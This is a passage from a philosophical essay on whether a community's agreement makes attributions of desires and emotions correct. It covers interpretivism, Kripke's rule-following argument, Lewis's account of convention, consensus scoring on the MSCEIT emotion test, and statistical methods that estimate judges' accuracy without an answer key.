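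Some of Byrne's other objections are stranger. Someone's beliefs might produce rays that confuse every onlooker. Someone with extraordinarily sharp senses might believe, on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching, and would stop believing it if anyone started watching. Another objection, about language, is more everyday. An interpreter with ordinary methods who went to China might not learn Chinese, and if we give her the language, we have already told her a good deal about what people there believe. The strange cases matter because a claim that holds a priori can't have even one conceivable exception. Someone who only wants a workable standard for real people can ignore the rays, but the rabbit and the house are harder to ignore because cases like them happen every day.

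Byrne also considers the weaker claim that the interpreter may miss some of a person's attitudes but is always right about those she does attribute. This fails too, because a man who reaches for a cup seems to believe that there is a cup in front of him, but he may think he is being tricked and be hiding his suspicions. Ruth's friends also credited her with a desire she lacks.

Byrne's objections count only against the view that an interpreter helps determine what people want. They are compatible with the view that people's dispositions to behave determine it, and they don't imply that Ruth's desire is something beyond all she would do, say or feel.

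### Room for error

Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, agrees that an infallible ordinary interpreter and an ideal one are both unacceptable, but thinks interpretivists need neither. In Curry's example, George pretends to be a vegetarian on moral grounds to impress his new boss, Nadia, who concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. She is right about what someone with that belief is like, including that they would pass up burgers when alone, but wrong to think that George fits this model. Curry proposes that to have an attitude is to fit an interpreter's model of someone with that attitude well enough, whether or not anyone notices. Nadia's model therefore helps to settle what George believes, while her judgement only tracks whether he fits it.

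This deals with Ruth as first described. Her friends presumably think that a woman who wants to stay in her house would turn down a good offer even if her daughter didn't need the place. Ruth would accept the offer, so the friends are wrong by their own model. Poslajko concedes that Curry's account allows for mistakes.

Whether more than one attribution can be correct depends on whose model counts. Curry (2020) describes a priest and a deacon who agree about everything a parishioner does, thinks and feels. She goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but she has told her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The deacon says that she does not believe in the resurrection, and the priest says that she does. Curry argues that both may be right, each relative to his own model. The parishioner's own model gives a further answer, which may rest on better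 evidence but does not overrule theirs. The community's norms put pressure on everyone to use similar models, but they do not overrule those answers either.

Suppose Ruth's friends find out everything, including what she would do if her daughter went abroad. They might still say that she wants to stay, because they think that a mother who gives something up for her child really wants what the child wants. Ruth thinks she is sacrificing what she wants. On Curry's account, the friends are right relative to their model, and Ruth is right relative to hers. So Curry can explain mistakes that come from missing evidence, but not a fault in the way a whole group reads people. The second kind of mistake is the greater worry for Armstrong's proposal, because if everyone interprets people using the same machinery, everyone will make it. Curry would probably reply that there is no neutral standard for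 faulting the friends' model. But someone who wants to help Ruth still has to choose between the two readings to decide whether to look for a flat.

Poslajko's remaining complaint is that Curry never explains how models could make it the case that people have attitudes. One could accept everything Curry says about how people use models and still hold that beliefs are definite states in the head, which the models approximate, or that there are no beliefs and talk of them is a useful fiction. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (2023), Curry answers that beliefs could not exist without interpreters' models, and compares beliefs to the nutritiousness of a peach. If there were no digestive systems, a peach would contain the same chemicals, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. Similarly, Ruth would have the same dispositions if nobody had ever interpreted anyone,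 but nothing would group them together as a desire to move.

Poslajko prefers a simpler theory in which attitudes are patterns of disposition and some cases have no definite answer. Curry asks what picks out the relevant pattern, if not the models people use, and Poslajko admits that the simpler theory needs more work. But this dispute matters little to whether the friends' agreement makes them right, because on both theories what Ruth is disposed to do counts for more than what her friends say about her.

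Bruno Mölder (2025), in *Belief*, looks for a standard between the ordinary interpreter and the ideal one. He holds that people have the attitudes that are "canonically ascribable" to them. An ascription is canonical if it combines the available information coherently and would not need revision if someone actually made it. The information includes the person's behaviour, circumstances and background, and the other attitudes one could ascribe to them. Ordinary interpreters can meet this standard or fall short of it.

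Poslajko had objected that this gives interpretation no role, since nobody needs to make the ascription. People chose to call rocks more than 25.6 centimetres across boulders, but classifying rocks does not bring boulders into existence. Mölder replies that once people have chosen the limit, measuring a rock is enough to determine whether it is a boulder. No such rule exists for combining fresh paint, roses and years of remarks into a desire, so each new case requires a competent interpreter.

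Mölder is probably right that no rule can replace the interpreter's judgement, but this doesn't show that the interpreter's judgement makes an attribution correct. A doctor who makes a diagnosis from untidy symptoms also uses judgement that no rule captures, but whether the patient has the disease doesn't depend on that judgement. It is also unclear which evidence could force a revision. If only the evidence that Ruth's friends can gather counts, their claim that she wants to stay may never need revising, and they are right after all. If the evidence includes what she would do in situations that never arise, the standard moves back towards the ideal interpreter. Curry adds that Mölder relies on what is normal in a community without saying which community. For the parishioner, it could be the congregation, the diocese or the whole of Western culture.

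### Ideal convergence and actual agreement

The intersubjective standard concerns competent interpreters who have all the evidence. Ruth's friends lack the most important part of that evidence, so their agreement neither refutes the standard nor satisfies it. Anyone who wants to rely on the standard has to show that what people now agree on is a good guide to what better-placed interpreters would say, and it may not be. So even a convinced interpretivist has to treat actual agreement as evidence and ask where it came from. And if a priest and a deacon can know everything about a parishioner and still disagree, some questions about what people believe or want may have no ideal verdict that present agreement could be evidence for.

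## Community agreement and convention as the standard of correctness

On the conventionalist standard, Ruth wants to stay in her house if the people around her count behaviour like hers as showing a wish to stay. *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument for giving a community this kind of authority. In it, the philosopher Saul Kripke set out Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules as they had struck him. Kripke did not endorse the argument, and many scholars deny that it is Wittgenstein's, so philosophers credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

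### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Saying that you learned a general rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result, doesn't settle which you meant, because you have only counted small heaps and your word "count" may also have meant a procedure that changes at 57. The sceptic lets you remember everything you have ever done or thought. If you still can't point to anything that made plus what you meant, the sceptic concludes that nothing did.

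The argument applies to desires because a desire, like a rule, sorts what happens into what fits it and what doesn't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), smoking one brand of cigar satisfies a desire for that brand, and smoking another doesn't. The diner's lunches so far fit a desire for cake, but they also fit a desire for cake until December and salad from January. Her thoughts about cake don't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret those too. (The argument is only about what would satisfy her. It does not touch on how strong the desire is.)

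Her dispositions, meaning what she would do in situations that have not come up, look more promising, but Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, illustrates this with two calculators. An engineer designed the first to add, but a hardware fault makes it give some wrong answers. Another engineer designed the second to give exactly the same answers as the first. The machines may be physically identical, although only the first is making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem has the same structure, with the reward corresponding to the intended function and the planner to the fault. The example suggests that the standard of correctness for a calculator has to come from outside the calculator.

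Nobody designed the diner, so Kripke's Wittgenstein looks to the people around her for a standard of correctness. Blackburn is less sure that other people are needed. A creature that calculates may also be disposed to check its answers and withdraw some of them, and these dispositions might show which function it is trying to compute. The diner's regrets might similarly show what she values when she chooses lunch, though Armstrong found that regret needs interpreting as well.

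### A licence to speak

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that nothing about Jones makes it a fact that he means plus. But he holds that people may still say Jones means plus if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and if his wrong answers look like ordinary slips. Saying so is also useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives an example from Kripke's book, in which a customer hands a grocer a note for five red apples. The transaction works because they both use "five", "red" and "apple" in the same way. On this view, nothing deeper explains why people agree, but the practice would collapse if they didn't.

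Kripke expressly rejects the theory that the correct answer is whatever everyone would say, though his account is easy to misread that way. He says he is describing when people make such statements, not giving necessary and sufficient conditions for their truth. If he gave such conditions, the sceptic could attack them like any others. On this account, agreement entitles Ruth's friends to say that she wants to stay, but it does not make what they say true.

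Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that without truth conditions, one can only record the circumstances in which people attribute meanings, and has no basis for correcting them. Such a record is less than a conventionalist needs. A machine built on it could identify when people say that someone wants something, but not whether they ought to say it.

Boghossian also doubts that other people's answers are the test. If I were drunk, I would not refuse to credit Jones with addition because his answers differed from mine. I would compare his answers with mine only if I had been adding reliably, and even then I would be requiring him to give the correct sum rather than to agree with me. The same seems true of values. Nobody wants an attribution to agree with the opinion of a friend who judges people's values badly, and calling the friend a bad judge already assumes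 that there is something to get wrong.

The account may undermine itself. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. Wright (1984) argues in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* that if there are no facts about meaning, there can be no facts about which sentences are true, including the sceptic's own conclusion. Wright thinks the sceptic's argument must therefore contain a mistake. If it does, whether the diner wants cake or cake until December may not depend on her community.

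### A cow on a dark night

Other philosophers have gone further than Kripke's Wittgenstein. Malcolm holds in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules* that within a community "a common agreement in actions fixes the meaning of a rule". Wright wrote in an earlier book that a community has no authority above it and therefore "no standard to meet". On the simplest version of this view, using a word correctly means using it as the community is disposed to use it.

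Boghossian objects that people with similar eyes and brains make similar mistakes. On a dark enough night, I will call a horsey-looking cow a horse, and 17,000 people like me will independently do the same. If agreement fixes correct use, none of us is wrong, and our word "horse" has always meant something like "horse, or cow that looks like one in the dark" rather than just "horse". The same would be true of almost every other word, since a whole community can mistake almost anything for something else under some conditions.

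Blackburn describes a case where agreement is the standard. The members of an orchestra have no score and no memory of how a piece should go, and care only about harmony. If nearly everyone is playing notes from the chord of C major, a player who hits C sharp is wrong solely because the others are in harmony. But if everyone else suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 is 5, someone who went on saying 125 would still be right.

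Boghossian allows that agreement people reach without collusion usually gives some reason to accept a judgement. That supports the evidential reading. A community can decide what the word "horse" covers, but whether a particular animal is a horse then depends on the animal.

Anyone can return to the field in the morning and see the cow clearly, but nobody can observe Ruth's desire that directly, because whatever she does or says next will also need interpreting. A conventionalist could therefore argue that the objection holds for cows but not for desires.

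However, people don't talk about wants as if this were so. Suppose Ruth's daughter does go abroad, and Ruth rings the estate agent. Her friends would probably say that they had been wrong about her for years, not that she had wanted to stay until she picked up the phone. In practice, they treat her desire as something they can all be wrong about, and a conventionalist, who takes shared practice as the standard of correctness, has to respect that.

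The objection has less force when everyone already knows everything relevant. A smoker lights a cigarette while wishing that she had never started. Her friends know about the craving, the wish and her three attempts to quit, but they still disagree about whether she wants the cigarette. They don't all seem to be missing some fact. A community might settle such a case by convention, much as people settled how large a rock must be to count as a boulder. But the convention would settle only how to describe her, and wouldn't help someone decide whether to hide her cigarettes.

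### Nods, bids and roses

David Lewis, who imagined the interpreter with every physical fact about Karl, also gave the standard account of convention in *Convention* (1969). He began with coordination problems, in which people want to match their actions to each other's and can do so in more than one way. For example, when a telephone call cuts off, both people want to go on talking. If both ring back, each finds the line engaged, and if both wait, the call doesn't resume. It doesn't matter who rings as long as the other waits.

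Suppose that in one town, when a call is cut off, the original caller always rings back. For Lewis, this regularity is a convention if nearly everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it given that the others do. There must also be an alternative, such as having the person who received the call ring back, that people would have preferred if everyone else had followed it. All this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

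Signals can solve problems of this kind. A guest who wants cake and a waiter who wants to bring the right thing need a way of saying yes. In most of Europe the guest nods, while in Bulgaria many people shake their heads. Either signal works if the guest and the waiter use the same one. Where nodding means yes, local practice makes a nod a request for cake, and that practice could have been different, which is exactly the conventionalist standard.

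Even here, the convention fixes what someone has said or done, but that may differ from what they want. A bidder who raises a paddle at an auction has offered the price the auctioneer just called. He may be buying for a client, or pushing up the price for the seller in the hope that someone else wins. The other people in the room know what he has bid, but they have to work out what he wants as they would without the convention. Some conventions make this harder, such as the one that requires polite thanks for any present.

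Ruth's pruning is not a signal. She is not trying to tell anyone anything, and would rather nobody guessed why she was doing it, so she and her friends are not trying to coordinate. Lewis's requirement that there be an alternative is also hard to meet. A town could have used a shake of the head for yes and got on just as well, but not if it took a long drink of water after a hot walk as a sign that the walker had not been thirsty. People who believed that would not bring water to a picnic, and their guests would go thirsty.

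Conventions govern the word "thirsty", and the townspeople could have used another one. But in Lewis's account of Karl, convention applies to language and does not determine what Karl wants.

### Readings that come true

A community might still make its interpretations correct by changing the people it interprets. Philosophers call this mindshaping. In *Mindshaping* (2013), Tadeusz Zawidzki starts from much the same difficulty as Armstrong. Armstrong pointed to the machinery that interpreters share, but Zawidzki thinks interpretation works in large part because the people being interpreted have already been shaped. Children copy adults, adults teach and correct them, neighbours punish odd behaviour, and people try to live up to the stories they tell about themselves. This makes people fairly alike and fairly predictable.

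Victoria McGeer, another philosopher, has similarly argued that everyday talk about minds regulates people as well as describing them. If a man tells his friends that he wants to learn the cello, they will ask how the lessons are going. He then has to practise or explain himself, so a year later the claim that he wants to learn the cello may be truer than when he first made it.

An experiment by Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen, published in 1975, shows the effect on a small scale. Adults repeatedly told one class of Chicago schoolchildren that they were tidy, told a second class that they ought to be tidy, and told a third class neither. The children told they were tidy dropped less litter, and the improvement lasted, while those told they ought to be tidy soon went back to their old habits. Each treatment was tried on only one class, so differences between the classes could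 account for some of this.

But the adults' claim that the children were tidy became true because the children started picking up wrappers. It was probably false when they made it on the first day. If the children had kept dropping wrappers, the adults would have been wrong however many of them agreed. In mindshaping, agreement can cause an attribution to become correct, but one still has to look at the target to find out whether it has.

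Agreement within a community does not always make an attribution of values correct. For generations, people in many countries commonly assumed that every young man would eventually want a wife, and parents, priests, employers and the law all encouraged young men to fit this assumption. Gay men grew up under the same pressure but wanted men anyway. Many of them married, which their neighbours took as confirmation. The neighbours followed their community's practice faithfully and were still wrong about what these men wanted, which the conventionalist standard implies is impossible.

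The case also shows why mindshaping makes agreement harder to use as evidence. Pressure to conform can change what people want or only what they let others see, and observers may not be able to tell the difference. Such pressure probably works best on things people can take up through practice, such as tidiness, manners or the cello, and seems to work much less well on hunger, pain and sexual attraction.

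### Whose practice counts

An English visitor in Sofia nods when the waiter offers cake. A nod can mean no in Bulgaria, but by English convention he has accepted. A sensible waiter who hears the accent will bring the cake, because the point of the convention is to find out what guests want. For signals, then, the best standard is usually the convention of the community that the person being interpreted belongs to.

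It is less clear what to say about someone with no community. Kripke considered Robinson Crusoe, and wrote that if we think of him as following rules, "we are taking him into our community". Kusch, in *Normativity and Community*, finds this incoherent and defends a stricter view, on which people can follow a rule only while they belong to a group whose other members follow the same rule. Blackburn thinks Crusoe can follow rules alone. In an example he borrows from Michael Dummett, a Crusoe who has been alone since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. This Crusoe has a technique, and would have it whatever any community thought of him. The dispute is about rules, but Blackburn's position seems easier to defend for desires. If Crusoe digs for water every morning, it is hard to believe that his wanting water depends on people who have never met him.

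Communities differ in how much weight they give intentions when judging wrongdoing. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues presented stories about wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. In the stories, someone harmed another person, stole, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either on purpose or by accident, and participants judged how bad the act was. Intentions made some difference everywhere, but the difference was large in Los Angeles and very small on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Societies also differed over which excuses made an act less bad.

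The stories made clear whether the act was deliberate, so the participants disagreed about how much the wrongdoer's intention mattered, not about what it was. The study therefore does not show that people in Fiji and California would interpret the same behaviour differently, but it is evidence against a single human practice of judging people by their intentions, which a conventionalist could use as the standard for everyone.

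In some societies, people avoid saying what others think or want. In 2008, the anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey collected work on this, much of it from Papua New Guinea and other parts of the Pacific, where many people say that nobody can know what is in another person's heart. Bambi Schieffelin found that Bosavi adults in Papua New Guinea would not guess aloud what a small child's unclear words meant, something middle-class American parents do constantly.

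If correct attributions are those a community's practice supports, then hardly any attribution of an undeclared desire could be correct in such a place. Taken literally, this means that people there want almost nothing they have not announced. Yet they court, bargain and quarrel over land like people everywhere else, which they could hardly do without some idea of what the others wanted.

The reluctance may have more to do with what people will say, or pay attention to, than with what they can work out. Rita McNamara and colleagues returned to the question on Yasawa in a 2019 study. Islanders at first judged people who had caused harm by accident more harshly than people who had tried to cause harm and failed. When the researchers got them to think about thoughts before judging, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. It seems that the islanders could take account of intentions but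 customarily paid attention to other things. A conventionalist would have to say whether the community's practice is what its members ordinarily say about each other or what they conclude when someone asks them to think about it.

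## Emotion tests scored by majority answer

Anyone who writes a test needs an answer key, and so has to decide in advance whose judgement counts. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) measures how well people reason about emotions. In one task, people look at a photograph of a face and rate how much happiness, fear or anger it expresses. For about two decades, the test's developers based the key on agreement, first among ordinary people and then among experts. They abandoned this method in 2025. The test is relevant to values, though emotions are not values, because people tend to get angry about things they care about. Its critics also had thousands of recorded answers to examine.

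### A key made from answers

Consensus scoring bases a test's answer key on the answers of a norm group, a large sample of people who have taken the test. *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) explains the method using a photograph of a face and four possible answers. Under proportion scoring, an answer's score is the proportion of the norm group that chose it. Under mode scoring, the most popular answer earns one point and the others earn none.

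| Answer | Share of norm group | Proportion score | Mode score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sad | 60% | 0.60 | 1 |
| Scared | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Angry | 15% | 0.15 | 0 |

The original MSCEIT used proportion scoring, which credits an answer according to the share of people who chose it. A question about a photographed face can therefore be scored without asking what the person felt. In *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*, MacCann, Roberts and colleagues (2004) compared five kinds of consensus scoring on two MSCEIT tasks and found proportion and mode scoring the most promising.

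Mayer, Salovey and colleagues justified the method in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001) by arguing that emotional expression is a product of evolution, so people should largely agree about what it means. They also argued that a physicist can prove by experiment that heavy objects don't fall faster than light ones, even if most people believe they do, whereas an expert on emotions studies people and so becomes an expert partly by studying what the group agrees on.

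This is close to the intersubjective standard, but Mayer and colleagues did not apply it consistently. In the same article, they ask why Billy beat up Bobby. Most people would answer that Billy was unhappy with himself, but the research they cite suggests that bullies tend to have high self-esteem. If the research is right, the popular answer is wrong, so agreement is only evidence about Billy's motive and does not make an answer correct.

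In *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence* (2005), Legree, Psotka and colleagues defended consensus scoring by imagining a vocabulary test for American colonists before Noah Webster published his dictionary. The tester has no book to check whether "bed" can mean a patch of flowers, and professors at Oxford might not recognise "hickory" or "skunk". The best answer key would come from a survey of the colonists. This is right for the meanings of words, but a survey on whether skunks carry rabies would show only what the colonists believed. A question about what someone feels seems more like the question about rabies.

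### When a smaller group answers differently

Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews suggested in 2001 that the test might be measuring conformity. Barchard and Russell later worked out who would be disadvantaged if it did. Suppose the norm group consists of 900 townspeople and 100 islanders. 70% of the townspeople say a certain face is "sad" and 30% say "angry", while the islanders' percentages are reversed. Overall, 66% answer "sad", so mode scoring treats "sad" as correct. The townspeople then average 0.70 on this question and the islanders 0.30. With 900 islanders and 100 townspeople, "angry" would be correct and the two averages would swap, even though each group's answers were the same as before.

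Barchard and Russell found no form of mode scoring that reliably avoids this. Giving each group its own key would mean assuming that the groups are equally skilled, which is absurd if one of them consists of experts. They recommend proportion scoring instead, because it does not necessarily penalise the smaller group. In one of their examples, a group that splits 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% over four answers averages 0.344 on its own key and slightly more, 0.350, on the key of a group that splits 40% and 60% over the first two answers.

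However, the exchange is very bad for the other group, which averages 0.52 on its own key and 0.35 on the first group's. This is typical. Let a and b be the shares of the two groups that choose a given answer, and let w be the larger group's share of the whole norm group. If either group is equally likely to be the larger one, then under proportion scoring the larger group has an average advantage of

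$$\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sum_j (a_j-b_j)^2$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers. This is above zero whenever the groups differ in size and answer differently. For the townspeople and islanders it comes to 0.13, compared with 0.40 under mode scoring. Barchard and Russell are right to prefer proportion scoring, but it reduces the penalty for belonging to a small group without removing it.

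The penalty is greatest when the members of each group agree with one another but not with the other group. If every townsperson answered "sad" and every islander "angry", the townspeople would score 0.90 and the islanders 0.10, even under proportion scoring. Barchard and Russell don't expect such splits often when a test measures ability, but they think questions about people's values, beliefs or interests could produce them. The islanders might be correctly reading the face of another islander and still score as poor judges of their own neighbours.

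### Twenty-one experts

A natural remedy is to take the key from experts. For an earlier version of the test, two of its developers had supplied the expert answers themselves. Roberts and his co-authors compared the overall ability scores that the expert key and the popular key produced, and found a correlation of only 0.26. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 that they have no such relation.)

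Mayer, Salovey and colleagues then gave the MSCEIT to 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (2003) compared these experts' answers with those of 2,112 other people. The experts chose many of the same answers as everyone else, but they agreed with one another more than other people did, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as it does for faces. Test-takers' scores on the expert key and the popular key now correlated at 0.98.

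That correlation cannot show that the 21 experts knew more than anyone else, let alone that they were right. The answers of 21 passers-by would also have resembled the public's, because passers-by are a sample of the public, and a key based on their answers would also have given people very similar scores. The experts' closer agreement about faces is better evidence that they had learned something, though they may all have learned it from the same textbooks.

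Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, examined the test question by question, using answers from 729 people in French-speaking Belgium. The expert and popular keys correlated above 0.90 on 97 of the 141 questions, but on 12 questions the correlation was negative or close to zero. On several questions, the ablest people tended to choose a different answer from the experts. Fiori and colleagues measured ability with the expert key itself, so this shows a conflict within the key, not who was right about the faces. On 15 of the 20 questions about faces, the most common answer was that the emotion was absent, so people could do well on these questions without detecting any emotion.

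In *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012), Mayer, Salovey and Caruso still maintained that the scoring held up under scrutiny, but by 2025 all three had helped to replace it.

### The person in the photograph

A tester could also use target scoring, which counts an answer as correct if it matches what the target (the person in the photograph) reported feeling. Mayer's team tried this in the 1990s. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), Mayer, Caruso and colleagues call it a discarded approach, because it works only for some questions and because some targets "may respond idiosyncratically". Barchard and Russell add that often nobody asked the person at the time, and that people can be wrong about their own feelings.

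A target's report of his own emotion can be unusual and still be correct. Suppose a man photographed at a funeral reports that he felt relieved, and hardly anyone who sees his face would guess it. He may be confused about his feelings, or he may be relieved that his father's long and painful illness is over. A tester who throws out his report because it is unusual has gone back to consensus scoring. Pride and poor memory can distort the report, but most of these errors differ from those of strangers looking at a photograph, so a tester can use it to catch mistakes that all the strangers make.

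The 2025 revision uses what Mayer and colleagues call veridical scoring. They wrote 159 new questions and recruited eight psychologists who had published research on emotions. Each expert received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the research on each of the test's four areas, and used them to judge whether each possible answer deserved full, partial or no credit. The experts, four of them in person, then discussed the answers they disagreed about. Questions for which no clear answer emerged were removed from the test. After a pilot study, the panel reviewed eight questions that seemed unclear or wrongly scored, and discarded six.

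This key is independent of the majority's answers only where the research in the manuals relied on something other than onlookers' opinions. Some studies of emotion measure heart rate, or record what people do after someone insults them. In others, researchers show photographs to students and count which emotion word most of them choose. Experts who use a manual based on the second kind of study are given the majority's answers as findings. The panel was probably better informed than the 21 experts of 2003, who had answered without manuals or discussion. But discussion can also spread a mistake, so agreement among the eight experts is weaker evidence than it would be if they had answered separately.

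After the pilot study, Mayer and colleagues made the test more consistent by removing most of the questions that correlated weakly with people's overall scores. Test designers routinely do this, and it gets rid of many badly written questions. But if a mistaken theory had made most of the answer key wrong, this procedure would tend to remove the few correctly scored questions, because they would be the ones that didn't fit with the rest.

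Dropping disputed questions from a test is reasonable because the test needs only a sample of what people know about emotions. But someone who wants to help Ruth, the widow whose friends think she wants to stay in her house, can't drop the question of whether she wants to move, even if the answer is disputed.

### Recovering a lost answer key

Anthropologists have worked out when agreement is good evidence. Under certain conditions, researchers who have lost the answer key to a test can recover it from people's answers, according to the University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) deals with an anthropologist who asks people about their own culture without knowing the answers or who the experts are. Tennis players agree about the rules of tennis more than other people do, because the players know the rules and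 the others are guessing. Romney and colleagues therefore use agreement to estimate who knows most, and give those people's answers more weight.

In their model, a person's competence, D, is the probability that the person knows the answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know guesses at random among the L possible answers. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

$$P(\text{correct}) = D + \frac{1-D}{L}$$

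On yes-or-no questions, a judge who is right 80% of the time has a competence of 0.6. Two judges, i and j, give the same answer if both know it. If either is guessing, they match with probability 1/L. So the chance that they agree is

$$M_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}$$

For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, this gives 0.36 + 0.32, or 68%. Adding the 64% of questions both get right to the 4% both get wrong gives the same figure.

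Agreement between two judges reveals only the product of their competences, but a third judge makes it possible to separate them. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of yes-or-no questions, Ann and Carl on 70%, and Ben and Carl on 65%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, and Ann's competence satisfies

$$D_{\text{Ann}}^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30} = 0.64$$

Ann's competence is therefore 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.5 for Carl. They are right on 90%, 80% and 75% of the questions, which the researcher has worked out without an answer key. The researcher can now weight their votes. One judge who is right 90% of the time should outweigh five who are right 60% of the time, even if those five all agree. The one judge's odds of being right are 9 to 1, while the five judges' odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to about 7.6 to 1.

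But 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8, and the rates of agreement fit equally well if the competences are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5. Ann, Ben and Carl would then be right on only 10%, 20% and 25% of the questions. Two independent judges who are each right 20% of the time also agree on 68% of questions, because they are both wrong on 64% and both right on 4%. Their rate of agreement therefore cannot show whether they are usually right or usually wrong, and choosing the wrong sign reverses every answer in the recovered key. In the same way, the diner's choices between cake and salad revealed only the product of rationality and preference, which stays the same when both change sign.

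Romney and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption, since their model does not allow negative competence. That is sensible for many subjects. A person who knows nothing about tennis and guesses will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and would have to be systematically misled to do much worse. But a common misconception misleads people in this way. If a test consisted entirely of questions like the one about heavy objects, most people would score well below half and would agree with one another very often.

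The model also assumes that the same answer key applies to everyone, that each person answers independently of the others, and that each person is equally competent on every question. Researchers can partly check the first assumption. Romney and colleagues conclude that a group may not share a body of knowledge on a subject if some people's answers tend to be the opposite of other people's. In Guatemala, for example, the women they studied largely agreed about which diseases are contagious but not about which ones call for "hot" or "cold" remedies.

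The method recovers the culture's answer. If everyone in a village believed that people catch malaria by shaking hands, it would return "contagious by touch" with high confidence. An anthropologist could correctly record that answer as the village's belief, but a doctor would be wrong to act on it.

Repeating the questions does not remove this difficulty. James Boster led Aguaruna people through manioc gardens, asked them to name each plant's variety, and later repeated the test. Those who had agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers across the two tests. Romney and colleagues accept Boster's conclusion that agreement indicates knowledge. The result is good evidence that these people were not guessing, but a settled misconception would also produce the same answers twice.

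### Errors that judges share

Doctors face a similar problem when no test can establish for certain which patients have a disease. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in such cases, and applied their method to five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. A researcher can begin by treating the majority's rating of each patient as probably true and counting how often each anaesthetist departs from it. These error rates give a better estimate of each patient's fitness, because the more reliable anaesthetists count for more. The researcher then uses that estimate to improve the error rates, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

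The method can detect that one anaesthetist habitually rates patients as too healthy, and correct for it. But if all five do so, it can't detect the error, because there are no other ratings to compare theirs with. Starting from the majority rating also assumes that most of the observers are usually right. If the only ratings were fit and unfit, the model would match the data equally well with every patient's inferred label swapped and every error rate reversed.

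*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) includes an example in which three doctors read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. All three saw thickening of the lining of the lungs in 34 of the men, and none saw it in 1,513. Walter and Irwig estimate that the first and third doctors each missed about a quarter of the true cases, while the second missed 36% and also raised more false alarms.

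The second doctor may have been less accurate or, as Walter and Irwig point out, may have applied different criteria. The first and third doctors may also have tended to make the same mistakes, in which case the second might have been the best of the three. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because three doctors supply seven independent numbers and the model needs all seven to estimate the error rates and the frequency of the disease. A fourth doctor would have left six numbers for testing whether the model fits.

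To see how shared errors affect a majority vote, suppose again that each judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, this time in two different panels. In the first, the judges err independently. In the second, all the judges get the same tenth of the questions wrong, perhaps because a miserable person is smiling politely, and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if one question in ten fools everyone |
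|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 11 | 99% | 90% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

Adding judges to the second panel cannot raise its accuracy above 90%. The panel's level of agreement also makes its judges seem more accurate than they are. Any two of them agree on 82% of questions, compared with 68% in the first panel, because they give the same wrong answer to the questions that fool them both. Someone who put that 82% into Romney and colleagues' formula would conclude that each judge was right about 90% of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

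Unanimity is especially misleading here. On an ordinary question, eleven judges who each err one time in nine will all be right only 27% of the time. On a question that fools everyone, they will always be unanimous and wrong. So 29% of the panel's unanimous answers are wrong, whereas a single judge is wrong only 20% of the time. A vote of ten to one is almost certainly right, because a question that fools everyone would leave no dissenter. Real misleading questions fool most people rather than everyone, so real panels will not fit this pattern so neatly. But if interpreters use the same mental machinery, as Armstrong proposed, we should expect such questions, and complete agreement about someone's feelings or wants could be a reason to recheck the answer.

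### How often angry people scowl

Armstrong's example of a reading that everyone shares is that a red-faced man who shouts and throws a punch is probably angry. Psychologists have tested part of this reading, the link between scowling and anger. When they show people photographs of actors scowling and offer a short list of emotion words, most people choose "angry". Agreement drops when people have to find their own words.

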